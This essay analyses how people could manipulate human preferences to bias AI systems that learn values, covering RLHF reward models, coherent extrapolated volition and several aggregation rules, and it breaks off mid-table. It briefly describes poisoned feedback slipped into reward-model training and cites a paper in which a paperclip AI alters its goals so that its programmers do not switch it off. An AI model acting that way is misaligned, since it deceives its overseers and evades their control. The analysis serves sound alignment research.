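# Adversarial manipulation of human preferences as a threat to AI systems that learn human values

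## How can an AI learn human values, and where can that learning be attacked?

Value learning means building an AI that infers what people value from evidence about them and then acts on what it infers. Designers then don't have to write human values down by hand or impose their own. But the AI's behavior also comes to depend on what people want at the time, and other people can change those wants, sometimes because an AI is about to act on them.

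Suppose a town of 10,000 will let an AI manage its land from next year. The AI will find out what the residents care about, weigh their wishes together and decide how to use the land. Most residents would like houses on the riverside common, but a faction of a few hundred wants to keep it as it is. The faction spends the year making its neighbours love the common instead of planning to lie to the AI. It makes ordinary arguments about floods and birds, but it also spreads a frightening rumour about the builders that it knows to be false, and runs a summer camp meant to leave teenagers with a loyalty they will never think to examine. By the time the AI starts work, most residents really do want to keep the common, so the AI reads their wishes correctly and keeps it.

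The AI did not malfunction. If something went wrong, it was in how the residents came to change their minds, and the AI had no information about that.

### From evidence to a decision

An AI that learns human values first collects evidence about people, such as their choices, ratings or answers to questions, and infers from it what each person values. It then applies an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's values into one ranking or decision. Among published work, Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, comes closest to laying out what can go wrong in this process. He describes three choices that designers must make before any such system can run: who counts as a member of society, how to measure each member's values, and how to combine them. Baum argues that designers cannot leave these choices to society's values, because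 society has no definite aggregate values until somebody has made these choices. For instance, democracies and markets both combine what people want, but markets give the rich a larger say.

Measuring values through behaviour requires some theory of how the one shows up in the other. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common theory, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes a choice *c* rises with the utility *U* she expects from it:

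$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes close to always taking the best option. A system that has observed enough of her choices can infer the utilities that best explain them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this model is too crude, partly because human errors are systematic rather than random, and partly because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They also point out that it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person would mean once her preferences change. This problem arises for each of the town's 10,000 residents.

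The best-known present-day example is the training of chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, which scores an AI's outputs and so stands in for what people want. The usual formula, as *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) gives it, goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It ties the scores *r* of two answers A and B to the chance that a rater prefers A:

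$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. They add a penalty that, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps it from drifting too far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this two-stage procedure standard, though some newer methods learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes reward models as "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems".

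Under this formula, if raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the reward model scores A about one point above B. If a campaign then manipulates the raters until they prefer A only 27% of the time, the reward model, retrained on their new comparisons, will score A about one point below B and will reflect the raters' preferences accurately, as it did before the campaign.

This is a modest kind of value learning, since a reward model covers only what raters think of a chatbot's answers and doesn't affect who gets the riverside common. When Baum surveyed the field in 2024, systems that combine a whole society's values and act on them were rare and used mainly for research, so most of the debate about them concerns proposed designs.

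### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the most ambitious of these designs. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B, so an AI that gave him box A would obey him without helping him. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition".

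Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everybody. The AI should do what people would agree on wanting if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more resolves the case of Fred and the boxes. Thinking faster covers conclusions that people would reach with more time or, as Yudkowsky stipulates, with better brains.

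The clause about the people we wish we were covers desires we would rather not have. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so the wish to kill Steve is not part of his volition.

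Growing up together means that the AI should model how people would develop through conversation and social pressure, including the kind that makes people nicer, rather than what each person would become in isolation. This matters for the town because, under CEV, people are supposed to change one another's minds, so influence does not count as contamination.

"Coherent" refers to how the extrapolated wishes of different people are combined. Yudkowsky wanted to weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also thought it should take less agreement to stop something than to bring it about, and that the AI should leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes differ widely. He had doubts about these rules before he finished the essay, and in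 a later passage he described them as things the starting version of CEV might or might not contain.

Yudkowsky offered CEV as a starting version rather than the final arrangement. He called it an "initial dynamic", a procedure for working out what humanity would want in its place, which could rewrite itself or shut itself down if that was the answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on a wiki about AI alignment, adds that CEV is unsuitable for the first advanced AI anyone builds. It would give the AI an open-ended mission to carry out on its own, it involves recursion, and even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and loaded with values. The page recommends beginning with an AI that performs limited tasks and keeping CEV as a goal that a project's members could agree on for their second advanced AI.

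### Whose values go in

Any such scheme needs an extrapolation base, the set of people whose values the AI extrapolates and combines. Yudkowsky chose the billions of humans alive today, mostly for reasons of fairness and peace. He argued that programmers have done nothing to deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and that a scheme favouring one group would give all the others a motive to fight over who writes the code. He imagined exchanging advice with a rival team whose creed he detested. Neither side could expect the other to extrapolate only its rival's values, so the advice each could give was to include everyone.

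Arbital gives reasons for extrapolating only the wishes of living humans. If people would care about animals after enough reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway, and if they would not, including animals from the start would lock in a mistake. An extrapolated animal might also want something very strange. The dead are harder to exclude on these grounds, since their values probably resemble ours. The argument for excluding them is that "people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that people could agree on without long negotiation, and that the living can extend it later if they think that fairer. Infants and uncontacted tribes are included because they will have to live in the resulting future.

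A commenter on the same page was not persuaded that this boundary stands out. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want future generations to count. Equal votes could also cause the conflict they are meant to avoid, because they would take influence from most of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The objection seems fair. "Everyone alive now" is a reasonable convention, but only a convention, and it makes the outcome depend on who is alive when values are read and what those people are like by then.

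### Four ways to attack the learner

The faction in the town has four quite different things it could do.

People could mislead the AI by misreporting, which means stating values they do not hold. For example, a resident who mildly prefers the village common to new houses might tell the AI that building on it would ruin her life. Voters misreport when they abandon their favourite candidate for one who can win. Baum cites proofs from the 1970s by Gibbard and Satterthwaite that, under common conditions, no voting scheme can remove the incentive to misreport. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) ought to be less exposed to misreporting than a questionnaire, since Yudkowsky imagined an AI that might work from a complete readout of a person's brain.

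An attacker could break into the system and alter the records of the residents' answers, much as a hacker might alter the totals in a voting machine. The residents' values would stay the same, and they would still answer honestly. Baum also lists adversarial input, which an attacker designs to make a machine-learning system misinterpret what it is shown. One example is poisoned feedback, where an attacker slips corrupt comparisons into a reward model's training data.

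An attacker could change whose values the AI counts. In Baum's example, one country builds a powerful AI and instructs it to follow the values of all living humans. A second country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills everyone in the first, and the AI then follows the values of the people who remain. Creating new people would work as well as killing existing ones, if it were quick enough. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe that minds running on computers could multiply that quickly, because software can be copied as fast as someone can supply hardware. They add that an enormous majority of copies would have a democratic claim to political control. They think that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One remedy they suggest is to make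 a person share a single vote with all of her copies.

Finally, the faction could change what the residents want, as it did in the story. False reports and tampered data make the AI wrong about what people value, and better measurement can reduce that error. Changes in who counts call for a better rule about membership. But when people's values have really changed, the AI makes no error by learning the new ones, and improving its accuracy only makes it match them more closely.

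Designers also cannot simply forbid such changes. Baum's definition of manipulation is broad enough to include teaching ethics, which he considers good, as well as disinformation and the forced assimilation of minorities. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are acceptable. Baum argues that the standard for deciding cannot come from society's aggregate values, because it partly determines those values.

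Extrapolation would probably defeat only some forms of this attack, although Baum suggests that CEV might escape it and face others instead. Residents who turned against the houses because of the false rumour would turn back if they knew more. But the summer camp changed the teenagers' loyalties, and there may be no fact about the builders that would change them back. Extrapolation has to start from the person as she is now. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* contains the principle that taking a pill which changes what you think is right should not change what is right, and it rules out arguments that work by hacking the brain. Yet it also ties what is right for a person to her mind at a particular moment. If she took the pill last year, an AI that knows nothing of her earlier self will extrapolate from the values the pill gave her.

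Yudkowsky touched on the danger when he wrote that he would like his own choices to play some part in the extrapolation, but not in a way he could understand well enough to be tempted to manipulate his vote. Such obscurity offers little protection, because a faction doesn't need to follow the calculation in detail if it can guess how a change in people's values would shift the result.

### Who causes the change, and when

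Novikov (2022) states the worry about real changes plainly in *Humanity as an entity*, an online post that proposes an alternative to CEV. Replying to a reader, he asked what would happen if groups of people altered themselves to care intensely about some issue in order to influence the AI, or if a fast-spreading "mind virus" changed the values of most of humanity. He wanted an AI that would respond to "genuine changes" in human values and ignore "adversarial modification". He did not say how to tell them apart, and remarked that what "genuine" means is surely a very complex question. The line between *genuine value change* and *manipulated value change* is disputed. A genuine change should count as the person's own, while a manipulated one comes from a process that should deprive the new values of authority.

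Changes in what people want can be distinguished by who or what causes them. A group may change its own preferences (coordinated self-modification). A contagious idea, which spreads because it is good at spreading, may change them even if no one planned it. An outside party may influence people for its own ends, as the faction did to its neighbours (adversarial influence). The AI itself can also change what people want through its advice, or merely by selecting what to show them.

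Timing matters almost as much. If the AI learns people's values once and then acts, an attacker has to change those values before the AI learns them, and records from before the campaign might show what people used to want. If the AI keeps learning, as the town's would if it consulted the residents every year, the attacker can watch the results and try again. The AI's own conduct can then also shape the values it learns next.

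The simplest case is a group that changes its own values, since its members consent and nobody has to deceive them. How much they gain depends on the rule the AI uses to aggregate people's values. The reasoning in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* implies that there is a rule under which one person with sufficiently extreme wants could outvote billions. How far self-modification is a practical danger also depends on whether people who care about their present values would ever agree to trade them away. With contagious ideas and outside influence, consent becomes doubtful or disappears, and assessing the threat requires evidence about how far values actually move. The AI could use any of the same means to change the values it is learning. Some defences require judging which changes are genuine. An AI can go back to earlier values only if someone can say when the manipulation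 began, and protecting people's reflection requires some idea of what reflection should be free from. Changing the aggregation rule requires less, since it can limit what anyone gains from a change of values without judging where the change came from.

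## How can a group gain influence by changing its own values?

A group gains from changing its own values if the AI then does something that the members would have preferred before the change. Their opinion afterwards is a poor guide, because people who learn to love whatever was going to happen anyway will also be pleased. Whether a group can gain depends on the aggregation rule. Five rules that designers might use all allow such gains, but the change in values that works is different for each rule.

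In this example, 100 residents of the riverside town disagree about whether to keep the common (X) or build houses on it (Y). To rule out misreporting, the example has an AI that reads everyone's values perfectly and a group whose members really come to hold their new values.

### Wanting it more

The simplest rule adds up everyone's utilities as they stand. If $u_i(x)$ is how much person *i* values outcome *x*, the AI chooses the outcome with the largest total:

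$$W(x) = \sum_i u_i(x)$$

Sixty residents prefer the houses (Y) by one unit each and 40 prefer the common (X) by one unit each, so the houses win by 60 to 40. If the 40 come to care twice as much, the common wins by 80 to 60, although no resident has changed sides. Because there is no limit to how much a resident can care, a single resident who cared 61 times as much as each of her neighbours could defeat the 60 on her own. But if the 60 also double their intensity, the houses win by 120 to 80. The decision is then the same as it was at first, but everyone cares twice as much about it.

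Adding utilities also requires a unit that is the same for everyone, and people's choices do not supply one. Doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change how she ranks options or gambles. In the Boltzmann formula, doubling every utility has the same effect on choices as doubling β, so an AI that only watches what a resident does can't tell whether she cares twice as much or is twice as reliable at picking what she prefers. Designers would need some other measure of intensity. One candidate, from an Arbital example about pizza toppings, is how intensely a person enjoys something as measured in neurotransmitters. Under a measure like that, the faction would have to change how strongly its members feel.

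Reward models are open to a weaker version of this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes RLHF as fundamentally a problem of aggregating preferences. The raters' comparisons do not record how much anyone cares, but under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters who care more choose more consistently. If a rater's utility gap between two answers doubles from 1 to 2, she picks her preferred answer 88% of the time instead of 73%. If 60 raters prefer answer Y and 40 prefer answer X, all with a gap of 1, X wins about 45% of the comparisons. If the 40 double their gap, X wins about 51%, and the reward model will score it higher than Y. The effect is limited because no rater can choose X more than 100% of the time, so one fanatical rater could not outvote a billion who lean the other way.

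Designers still have a good reason to count intensity, because it protects minorities. Arbital's page on CEV argues that vegans should not need to seize control of the project to protect animals. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals once superintelligent AI exists, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Yudkowsky's remark about a strong 10% and a muddled 60% reflects the same idea. He wanted agreement to count for more when people back a wish with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and opposition to count for less when it is muddled, or self-contradictory. He gave no formula. If influence were the number of people multiplied by the strength of their feeling, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much as the 60% to outweigh them.

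Under these guidelines, a group could gain influence by feeling more strongly or by getting rid of its doubts. It would gain the most by wanting to prevent something specific, because Yudkowsky wanted a veto to require less agreement when its target was narrower. For example, a faction that wants no houses built on one particular common would have an advantage.

Yudkowsky demoted these guidelines to optional "auxiliary dynamics" for reasons unrelated to manipulation. He thought that rules forcing compromise would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better, and that a sufficiently strong win might need to include the power to rewrite the procedure entirely. If groups can manufacture strength, that power gives them more to gain, because a group that won once could also change the rules for everybody afterwards.

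### Turning against the compromise

Normalisation, which means rescaling each person's utilities so that they can be compared and added, takes away the reward for sheer intensity. The most obvious method sets everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst outcome at 0:

$$\hat{u}_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

A resident who comes to care twice as much about everything has the same scaled utilities as before. But she can still move the options in between. Suppose there is a compromise, Z, that puts houses on part of the common:

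| | Common (X) | Compromise (Z) | Houses (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 40 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Each of the 60 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 68 | 60 |

The compromise wins with 68. If the 60 who want houses come to detest it and rate it 0, its total falls to 32 and the houses win. Judged by their old values, the outcome for each of them has improved from 0.6 to 1. The houses would also win if all 60 rated the compromise just below 0.47 or so, or if only 14 of them came to rate it 0 while the other 46 kept their old views.

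Hardening in the same way would hurt the 40. If they rate the compromise at 0, its total falls to 36 and the houses win again, an outcome worth 0 to them by their old values, compared with 0.8 for the compromise. They can't raise the common's total above 40, however much they love it. Their best move is to grow fonder of the compromise. If they come to rate it 1, it survives unless the 60 rate it below a third. So although the scheme is supposed to treat everyone alike, it rewards the larger side for disliking the compromise and the smaller side for liking it.

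Scaling also rewards people for ceasing to care about other things. Suppose a resident rates the common at 1 and the houses at 0, but rates an accident at the chemical works upstream, which she dreads, at −99. Her utilities span 100 units, so scaling shrinks the gap between the common and the houses to 0.01. If she stops minding about the accident and rates it 0, the gap becomes 1, and her influence over the common grows a hundredfold. The AI will then put less weight on preventing the accident on her behalf, but she loses nothing if she can count on her neighbours to keep dreading it.

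### Wanting only one thing

Designers can soften this effect by looking at the whole spread of a person's utilities instead of just the two extremes. Equal-variance normalisation subtracts a person's average utility μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely her utilities vary:

$$\tilde{u}_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose the resident by the chemical works considers 100 equally weighted outcomes. One is the accident, and the rest are split about evenly between the common and the houses. Her gap between the common and the houses is now about 0.1, and forgetting about the accident raises it to 2. Her influence therefore grows twentyfold, compared with a hundredfold under scaling from 0 to 1.

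Unfortunately, the method gives more influence to people who want only one thing. Someone who rates half of the 100 outcomes at 1 and the other half at 0 has a σ of 0.5, so after dividing by σ, the gap between an outcome she likes and one she dislikes is 2. Someone who rates one outcome at 1 and the other 99 at 0 has utilities that hardly vary, so her σ is about 0.0995 and her gap is about 10. She can narrowly outvote five people of the first kind. With *N* equally weighted outcomes her gap is about √*N*, so her advantage grows with the number of things the AI could do.

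In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who wants one exact successor AI and regards every other as equally worthless. An AI with power over the whole world could do an enormous number of things, and small variations make little difference to ordinary people, so they always have many options close to the best and many close to the worst. Cederborg concludes that Bob would outvote billions of them, even if they all considered his outcome the worst one possible.

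He illustrates how many options there are by describing successor AIs in which each human has a delegate with between 0 and 10^20 votes. Varying one delegate's votes yields about 10^20 designs. If those were the only options, Bob's gap would be ten billion, enough to defeat nearly five billion people with gaps of 2. Varying two delegates' votes would raise Bob's gap to 10^20.

Cederborg finds the same problem with two other measures of spread. For example, if the AI used the average distance from the median, wanting one outcome out of 100 would give Bob a gap of 100. These methods do less damage when a single person is unsure which moral theory to believe and has a limited number of actions to choose from, which is the setting where researchers mainly discuss them.

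Bob seems to have an advantage however the AI counts its options, but its size depends heavily on the counting. With 100 outcomes, he defeats five people. To defeat billions, he needs an AI that treats vast numbers of nearly identical outcomes as separate and gives them equal weight. His opponents could also become more like him. Someone who is content with 99 outcomes and hates only Bob's also has a gap of about 10, and two such people would stop him.

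People like Bob are presumably very rare, but a faction could deliberately become more like him. Suppose that 300 of the town's 10,000 residents stop loving the common in a general way and come to want one exact plan for the riverside and nothing else. The other 9,700 all oppose that plan, agree on an alternative and each have a gap of 2, for a total of 19,400. The 300 win if each has a gap of about 65, which they will have once the AI considers about 4,200 plans. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions about paths, drains and benches are enough to produce 8,192 plans. The 300 have done well by their old values, provided that their plan keeps the common.

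### Becoming harder to satisfy

Instead of adding utilities, the AI could work out what deal the parties would reach by bargaining. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed, the AI would choose the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains:

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what the sides would get if talks failed. Doubling one side's utilities doubles the product for every outcome, so it doesn't change which outcome is chosen.

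Let the two sides divide the riverside, with a share *x* left as common and the remaining 1 − *x* used for houses. Neither side gets anything if talks fail. The first side's utility is $x^a$ and the second side's is $(1-x)^b$, so the AI maximises

$$x^a (1-x)^b$$

The product is largest where $a/x = b/(1-x)$, which gives the first side a share of

$$x = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The exponents describe how easily each side is satisfied. If *a* is 0.5, half the land is worth about 71% as much to the first side as all of it, and that side would accept a guaranteed quarter of the land instead of a coin-flip for the whole. If *a* is 1, half the land is worth half as much as the whole, and the first side would accept no less than a guaranteed half instead of the coin-flip.

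When both exponents are 0.5, the sides split the riverside equally. If the first side becomes harder to satisfy and moves to *a* = 1, its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Its members are better off even by their old values, under which their satisfaction rises from 0.71 to 0.82. The second side's satisfaction falls from 0.71 to 0.58, unless it makes the same change and restores the equal split. Someone haggling over a price can gain a similar advantage by pretending to be willing to walk away, but an AI that reads people's values perfectly would detect the pretence, so the members have to actually become less content with half.

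A side can also change how it feels about failing to reach a deal. With both exponents at 1, if the first side starts to mind failure less, so that having no deal is worth as much to it as a fifth of the riverside, its share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. It would do better still if failure became worse for its opponents. If failure would hurt them as much as owning the whole riverside would please them, then $d_2$ is −1, the product is $x(2-x)$, and the first side gets all the land. Normally a side can't arrange this just by changing its own values, because those values don't affect what happens to its opponents after a breakdown, but in one version of CEV they do.

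### Wanting to harm the others

CEV needs some way to settle disagreements between people who also disagree about how to settle disagreements. According to *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023), the most recently published version dates from 2016. It borrows a procedure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 for handling uncertainty between moral theories. Every human has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. They must negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, although it won't. Each delegate therefore compares any proposed deal with a random-dictator baseline, under which one participant drawn by lot decides everything.

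The imaginary lottery is meant to protect minorities. Because a majority might lose the draw, it has to offer the others something, which it would have no reason to do if it were certain of winning.

Cederborg noticed that this arrangement also helps fanatics. He imagines a small number of people who sincerely believe, and don't merely claim as a negotiating tactic, that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless the others agree to a lesser one. The heretics' delegates agree because they have to treat even a few votes for the maximum as a real chance of getting it. The lesser punishment can itself be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

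In a note that he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and put numbers on it. Imagine that 1% of people would create an outcome worth −100 to the others, and that everyone else would create one worth +1. For the 99%, the lottery is worth

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

An empty future, worth 0, would be better than that, so the 99% would accept it. They would let the 1% use all resources in exchange for not being harmed. Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to start from a random-dictator baseline.

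The same calculation shows how much a group's leverage depends on the harm it threatens. If the group makes up a share *p* of the population and would do harm *H* to everyone else, the others should be willing to give up as much as *p*(1 + *H*) of their +1 to avoid the lottery. A group of 1% that would keep everything for itself has an *H* of 0 and can demand 1%, its proportional share. If it would make the others as badly off as they could have been well off, *H* is 1 and it can demand 2%. At an *H* of 100 it can demand 101%, which is more than the others have to give. A smaller group has to threaten greater harm to reach that point. One sadist among five people has to threaten something more than four times as bad as the good outcome is good, while one person among eight billion has to threaten something about eight billion times as bad.

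The argument therefore depends on the worst suffering being much worse than the greatest happiness is good. That seems plausible for existing humans. One reader of Cederborg's post doubted it would hold for minds designed for their own welfare, and another thought there must be a limit to how bad an outcome can be. A limit would matter a good deal for the lone sadist among billions, but less for Yudkowsky's 1%, who only need something a hundred times as bad.

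Cederborg and Yudkowsky were writing about people who already hold such values. The idea that a group could adopt them on purpose is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same wherever the hatred came from. The hatred wouldn't have to be strong, because a dictator chosen by lot would act on even a mild wish for other people to suffer, as long as it conflicted with nothing she wanted more. The faction could keep its love of the common, add a sincere but mild wish to see everyone else suffer, and let its delegates trade away the suffering for the common and a great deal else. If a 1% faction expected nothing from the 99% of draws it would lose, it would accept this deal even if it valued the suffering up to 99 times as much as the common. If the deal fell through, the town would have several hundred people who really did want to hurt their neighbours.

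Removing the imaginary lottery would take away this advantage, but Cederborg argues that it would also give majorities complete control. He considers AIs that satisfy the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, which requires that an option win if it beats every other in a head-to-head vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49%, such an AI will hurt them. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares would not risk a civil war over this, but a powerful AI acting for it would remove that risk. Yudkowsky described a similar danger in 2004, writing that a bloc of 80% might vote to disenfranchise the remaining 20%, or to make sure that they grew up selfish too.

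Under majority rule, groups can gain influence by coming to agree with each other. Suppose 26 residents want a marina and oppose a playground, 25 want the playground and oppose the marina, and 49 oppose both. If the 51 care more about getting their own project than about stopping the other, no combination of projects beats all the rest. If each group comes to like the other's project as well, they form a solid majority and get both. Each group then has what mattered most to it under its old values. Cederborg adds that solid majorities could matter more than in ordinary politics if many people value sharing the majority's values as an end in itself. His remedy is to change the rule so that each person has a say over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

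### Would extrapolation undo the change?

CEV extrapolates from people's current values, so a natural objection is that extrapolation would undo any changes a group had made to its own values. Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who no longer wants to kill Steve once his hatred fades, suggests this. Several readers raised the objection with Cederborg. One thought that heresy might mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe, and that most moral disagreement comes from differences in experience and reflection, which extrapolation would smooth out. Another guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture after thinking about it properly.

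Cederborg answered that such a conviction can be very simple. His fanatic feels directly that an AI which lets heretics go unpunished is unethical, and didn't reach that view through reasoning that a new fact could undermine. An extrapolated version of him would accept such an AI only if the procedure rewrote his whole moral outlook in ways he would find horrific. Softening most fanatics through extrapolation would not be enough, because the parliament gives its largest bonus to whoever is still most determined to hurt others afterward.

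Cederborg's argument requires only that some fanatics would keep their values after ideal reflection. To show that extrapolation makes the parliament safe, his critics would have to show that almost none would. Neither side has any evidence about what people would want after such reflection, and it may be true that nobody would remain a fanatic.

Extrapolation would remove hatred more easily from a group that took it up as a tactic than from Cederborg's fanatics. Members who still held ideals like Fred's would lose their new hatred just as he loses his. CEV is also meant to take into account whether a person wants a given desire to count towards his volition. That might not help much here, since a member who had adopted the hatred for its bargaining power would want it to count. For the hatred to survive extrapolation, the group would also have to change its members' ideals, until they no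 longer wished to be kinder people.

The value changes that gain influence under the other rules are less vulnerable to extrapolation. A resident can come to detest the compromise, or to want more than half the land, without believing anything false or wanting anything she is ashamed of. So her new values may survive extrapolation as easily as the loyalties from the summer camp. A careful group would choose changes like these over spite. Spite may offer the largest gains, but people would have to give up wanting to be good to their neighbours just to gain a riverside common.

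## Would a group that cares about its present values do this?

The main reason to doubt that it would is that people judge a proposed change in their values by the values they already have. *Preference stability* gives the standard example, in which somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he expects that he would then murder people, which he now thinks is bad. Similarly, an AI that cared only about making paperclips would turn down a change that made it stop caring about them, since there would then be fewer paperclips. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that most advanced AI systems would protect their goals like this.

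The argument assumes that an agent judges the whole future by its present values. In the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter considered an agent that instead scores each moment by the values it holds at that moment. Such an agent would immediately want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. People are perhaps a little like this when they try to stop wanting what they can't have. But a group that thought this way would have no need to influence the AI, because it could change its own values so that it liked the houses.

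### When the objection fails

Gandhi's pill is bad by his present values because of what he would do after taking it. A group that changes its values for influence cares mostly about what the AI will do, and it may want the same thing from the AI before and after the change.

People's present values give them little reason to refuse a change that makes them want the same outcome more strongly or compromise on it less readily. The 40 residents who come to love the common twice as much already wanted it, and a side that becomes less content with half the land was already hoping for more.

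Omohundro allowed for an exception of this kind. An AI might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, because an opponent who believed the desire was real might not attack. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In their example, a paperclip-making AI whose programmers are likely to switch it off changes itself to care equally about paperclips and the programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips that way.

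Miller and colleagues think that three conditions explain most such cases: the agent expects to do better by its old values, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly see what it values. Among people, the last condition is often the hardest to meet, since anyone can claim to have become uncompromising. But if a value-learning AI reads people's values accurately, a group whose values have really changed doesn't have to convince anyone.

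The objection is stronger against some of the most effective changes. A resident who wants one exact plan for the riverside and nothing else has stopped caring about her children. One who has learned to want her neighbours to suffer may hurt them herself rather than wait for the AI to do it. Gandhi would have good reason to refuse either change, and so would most people who care about anything besides the common.

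### Expensive tastes

Philosophers encountered a similar problem in debates about equality. In *What is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) considered the view that a just society should make everyone's welfare equal. One of his counterexamples is Louis, whose case Cohen (1989) discusses in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*. Louis deliberately cultivates a taste for expensive food and drink, until he needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. A society committed to equal welfare would have to give him extra money.

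Suppose Louis and a neighbour share 100 units of resources, and each unit gives either of them one unit of welfare. They start with 50 each. Louis then trains himself until he needs twice as much for the same welfare. To keep their welfare equal, society gives him 67 units and his neighbour 33. Both now have a welfare of 33, so Louis has a third less welfare than before despite having a third more resources.

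Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, points out that choosing such tastes looks irrational and asks whether anyone would do it. For Louis, the answer depends on what he originally wanted. If he wanted to be content, he has made a mistake. But if the resources are acres of riverside and he wanted as much of it as possible to stay common land, 67 acres are better than 50 by his old values, however dissatisfied he now feels. People devoted to a cause therefore have more reason to cultivate expensive tastes than people who want to be content.

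Cohen replies to Louis that egalitarians should not pay for expensive tastes that people choose to develop. They should help people who could not avoid their tastes, such as Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. Paul could afford to go fishing, but he hates it and could not have helped hating it.

Designers could apply Cohen's principle by telling an AI to ignore any hardening that people chose. But a faction could then raise its children to be hard to satisfy. Like Paul and unlike Louis, the children would not have chosen their tastes, so an AI following the principle would count their needs in full. To exclude those needs, someone would have to judge which kinds of upbringing produce genuine values.

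### Binding oneself and sending someone else

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by making it harder for themselves to give way. One of his examples is a union whose leaders stir up the members before wage talks, until the members would see anything much below the full demand as a failure. The leaders then can't easily settle for less. This is close to what the faction might do, in that the leaders have changed what their own side will accept.

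In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied a related problem in which two sides report their utilities to an arbitrator, who uses Nash's bargaining solution to divide something between them. In the earlier riverside example, this would mean that each side does best to claim the highest exponent it can, whatever the other side claims. If exponents can't go above 1, both sides claim 1 and split the land equally. Crawford and Varian wrote about misreporting, but an AI that can't be fooled gives each side the same incentive to change its actual preferences to match the claim.

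A principal can also gain by sending a delegate whose goals differ from her own. In a model that Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd published in 1987, the owner of a firm cares only about profit but rewards her manager partly for sales. The manager produces more than he would if he cared only about profit, a competing firm cuts back in response, and the owner earns more. If both owners do this, each earns less than if neither had.

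The owner doesn't have to share her manager's enthusiasm for sales, and she can replace him later. A resident whose mind the AI reads directly can't use a delegate this way. She would have to change her own preferences, and afterwards there may be nobody who remembers the reason for the change.

### When the other side does it too

In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything below $80 unbearable will probably get $80, but if both agents have this preference, both get nothing. An agent that sees its opponent adopt the preference first would therefore do better to stay flexible and take the remaining $20. This gives both agents a reason to adopt it early, and they may do so at the same time.

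Under some rules, a side should harden even when its opponent already has. Suppose 50 residents want the common and 50 want the houses. Everyone values their favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and the compromise at 0.8. The AI adds up these utilities without rescaling them, and the compromise wins with 80, against 50 for each of the other options.

Either group can turn its members into zealots, who value their favourite at 2 and the compromise at 0. If only the lovers of the common do this, the common gets 100, the houses get 50 and the compromise gets 40. If both groups do it, the common and the houses each get 100, the compromise gets nothing, and the AI tosses a coin. Measured by the values that the residents started with, the results are as follows, with the lovers of the common first in each pair:

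| | Builders stay moderate | Builders become zealots |
|---|---|---|
| Lovers of the common stay moderate | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 1 |
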